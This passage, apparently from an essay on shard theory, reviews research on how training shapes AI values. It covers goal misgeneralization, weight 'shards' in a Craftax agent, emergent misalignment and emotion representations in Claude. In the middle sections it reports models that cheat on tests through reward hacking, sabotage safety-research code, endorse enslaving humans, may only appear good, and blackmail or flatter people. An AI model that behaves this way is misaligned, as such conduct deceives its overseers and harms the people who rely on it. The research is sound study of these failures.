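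A modest change in training fixed the problem. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level went on to collect coins anywhere. Because the coin was sometimes away from the wall during training, only the coin reliably predicted reward.

This is encouraging for anyone who can reward exactly what they want a learner to value, but it is a problem for Pope and Turner's account. The smile in their account corresponds to the coin, so varied experience should teach people to pursue the smile.

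### Weights that work like shards

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, a research write-up from June 2025, looked inside a trained agent for something like a goal. The agent was a neural network with about 5 million weights (connection strengths). It played Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, and received rewards for dozens of achievements such as making tools and killing monsters.

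The researcher first tried to predict the agent's next goal from its internal activity. This worked well, but predicting it from the screen worked equally well, so the activity gave no evidence of a goal beyond what could be guessed from the screen.

Changing the weights worked better. The researcher trained copies of the agent on a single reward each, such as killing cows or collecting coal, and then moved the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Moving between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original to perform the new task as well as the copy did. Adding the weights for two tasks usually produced an agent that did both. The sets of weights for hunting zombies and hunting skeletons overlapped a lot.

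The write-up compares these sets of weights to shards because they seem to make the agent respond to particular circumstances and can be strengthened separately. The comparison is reasonable, though the method favoured this result because the training penalised changes to the weights, which would tend to keep those changes small.

These shards are also like the baby's juice shard at its earliest stage, when seeing a pouch simply led the baby to grab it. The researcher found no sign of long-term planning toward a goal. A man who fits a stair gate while his son is asleep needs a shard at the later stage, when it guides his choice between imagined futures.

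### When one bad habit spreads

Experiments on language models have tested whether training one narrow kind of behaviour changes a model's character more generally. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 per cent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, sometimes saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers to these questions.

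In a second version, the user gave a good reason for wanting insecure code, such as a class on computer security. The assistant's code was the same, but the model's other answers stayed almost entirely normal. The training therefore seems to have affected the model through what the code implied about the assistant's intentions.

Betley's models learned by imitating examples rather than from reward. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied the effects of reward in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real training tasks where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, and other bad behaviour increased at the same time. When the researchers asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work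 about 12 per cent of the time.

They then repeated the training with an instruction saying that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated in almost every case, but its wider bad behaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The rewarded act was the same, but the instruction had changed its meaning. Similarly, a boy who bluffs at cards with his family isn't practising how to lie to them, because the game allows bluffing.

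This result fits the idea that reward strengthens whatever computations produced an act, not just the act itself. It is better evidence than the experiment in which toddlers got cubes for helping, because the researchers changed the framing and kept the reward the same. However, these models had already been trained on a huge amount of human writing, in which people who cheat often do other bad things. A learner that started from nothing would lack that association.

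Neither study tested whether kindness can spread in the same way. If it can, rewarding a model for reminding a user to take her medicine might make it more caring in general, but only if the model treats the reminder as something a caring assistant does.

In a related experiment, MacDiarmid and colleagues gave the model that had learned to cheat further training, which rewarded good behaviour in ordinary conversations. The model then behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when carrying out tasks. Shard theorists would expect good behaviour to be strongest in the circumstances where it earned reward. But the result doesn't rule out the possibility that the model learned when to appear good.

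### Emotions in a language model

A model that recognises distress could still be indifferent to it, as the selfish agents in the prisoner's dilemma were to their partners' losses. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for emotions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. For each of 171 emotions, such as "sad" or "desperate", they asked the model for 1,200 short stories about characters feeling that emotion. They then found a pattern for each emotion by averaging the model's internal activity over its stories and subtracting the average over all the stories.

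These patterns also appeared when a user described an emotional situation without naming the emotion. In one test, a user reported taking a painkiller for back pain, and the patterns changed as the dose rose from safe to dangerous while the rest of the message stayed the same. In another test, the pattern for "loving" appeared in all twelve situations, from a daughter's first steps to the death of a dog.

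It is less clear whose emotions these are. In those two tests, the researchers measured the patterns just before the model began its reply, so "loving" may reflect the tone of the coming answer rather than the user's feelings. They also found that the patterns represent whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, not one person's feelings over time. The model can still track a person's feelings by using earlier parts of the conversation.

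To see whether the patterns affect choices, Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64 and used its choices to give each activity an Elo rating, as in chess. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting tables 1,374, and helping to cheat elderly people out of their savings 583. The researchers then added an emotion pattern to the model's activity while it read about some of the activities. The "blissful" pattern raised their ratings by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. By the usual Elo formula, the model's chance of choosing an activity over an equally rated one would change from 50 per cent to about 77 per cent with "blissful" and 15 per cent with "hostile".

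This is a kind of sharing between self and other, since patterns taken from stories about other people changed the model's own preferences. It gives some support to the hope that a model trained on human writing has some of the mechanisms needed for spillover. But the researchers attached the emotion to an activity, not to a person, so the result doesn't show that a user's grief gives the model a preference for relieving it. Bliss may simply have made an activity sound more pleasant.

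The patterns that represent emotions also affect how often the model cheats on tasks, blackmails people or flatters them. Representing emotions can therefore influence a model's behaviour without making it kind. Sofroniew and colleagues add that this does not imply that the model feels anything.

### Care from crude social reward

None of these experiments tests Pope and Turner's central claim, that a crude reward for something like a smile can by itself produce concern for the person who smiles. The agents that helped others had a social preference built into their reward. The CoinRun and Craftax agents had no one to care about. The language models had already learned about kindness and cruelty from human writing.

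A direct test could modify Yoshida and Man's game so that the Possessor, instead of sharing the Partner's drive, got a small reward whenever the Partner smiled, as the Partner usually would after being fed. If the Possessor learned to feed the Partner, the researchers would still have to check whether it was only seeking smiles. They could hide the Partner's face, or offer a button that made the Partner smile without food, and see whether the Possessor still carried food across the grid.
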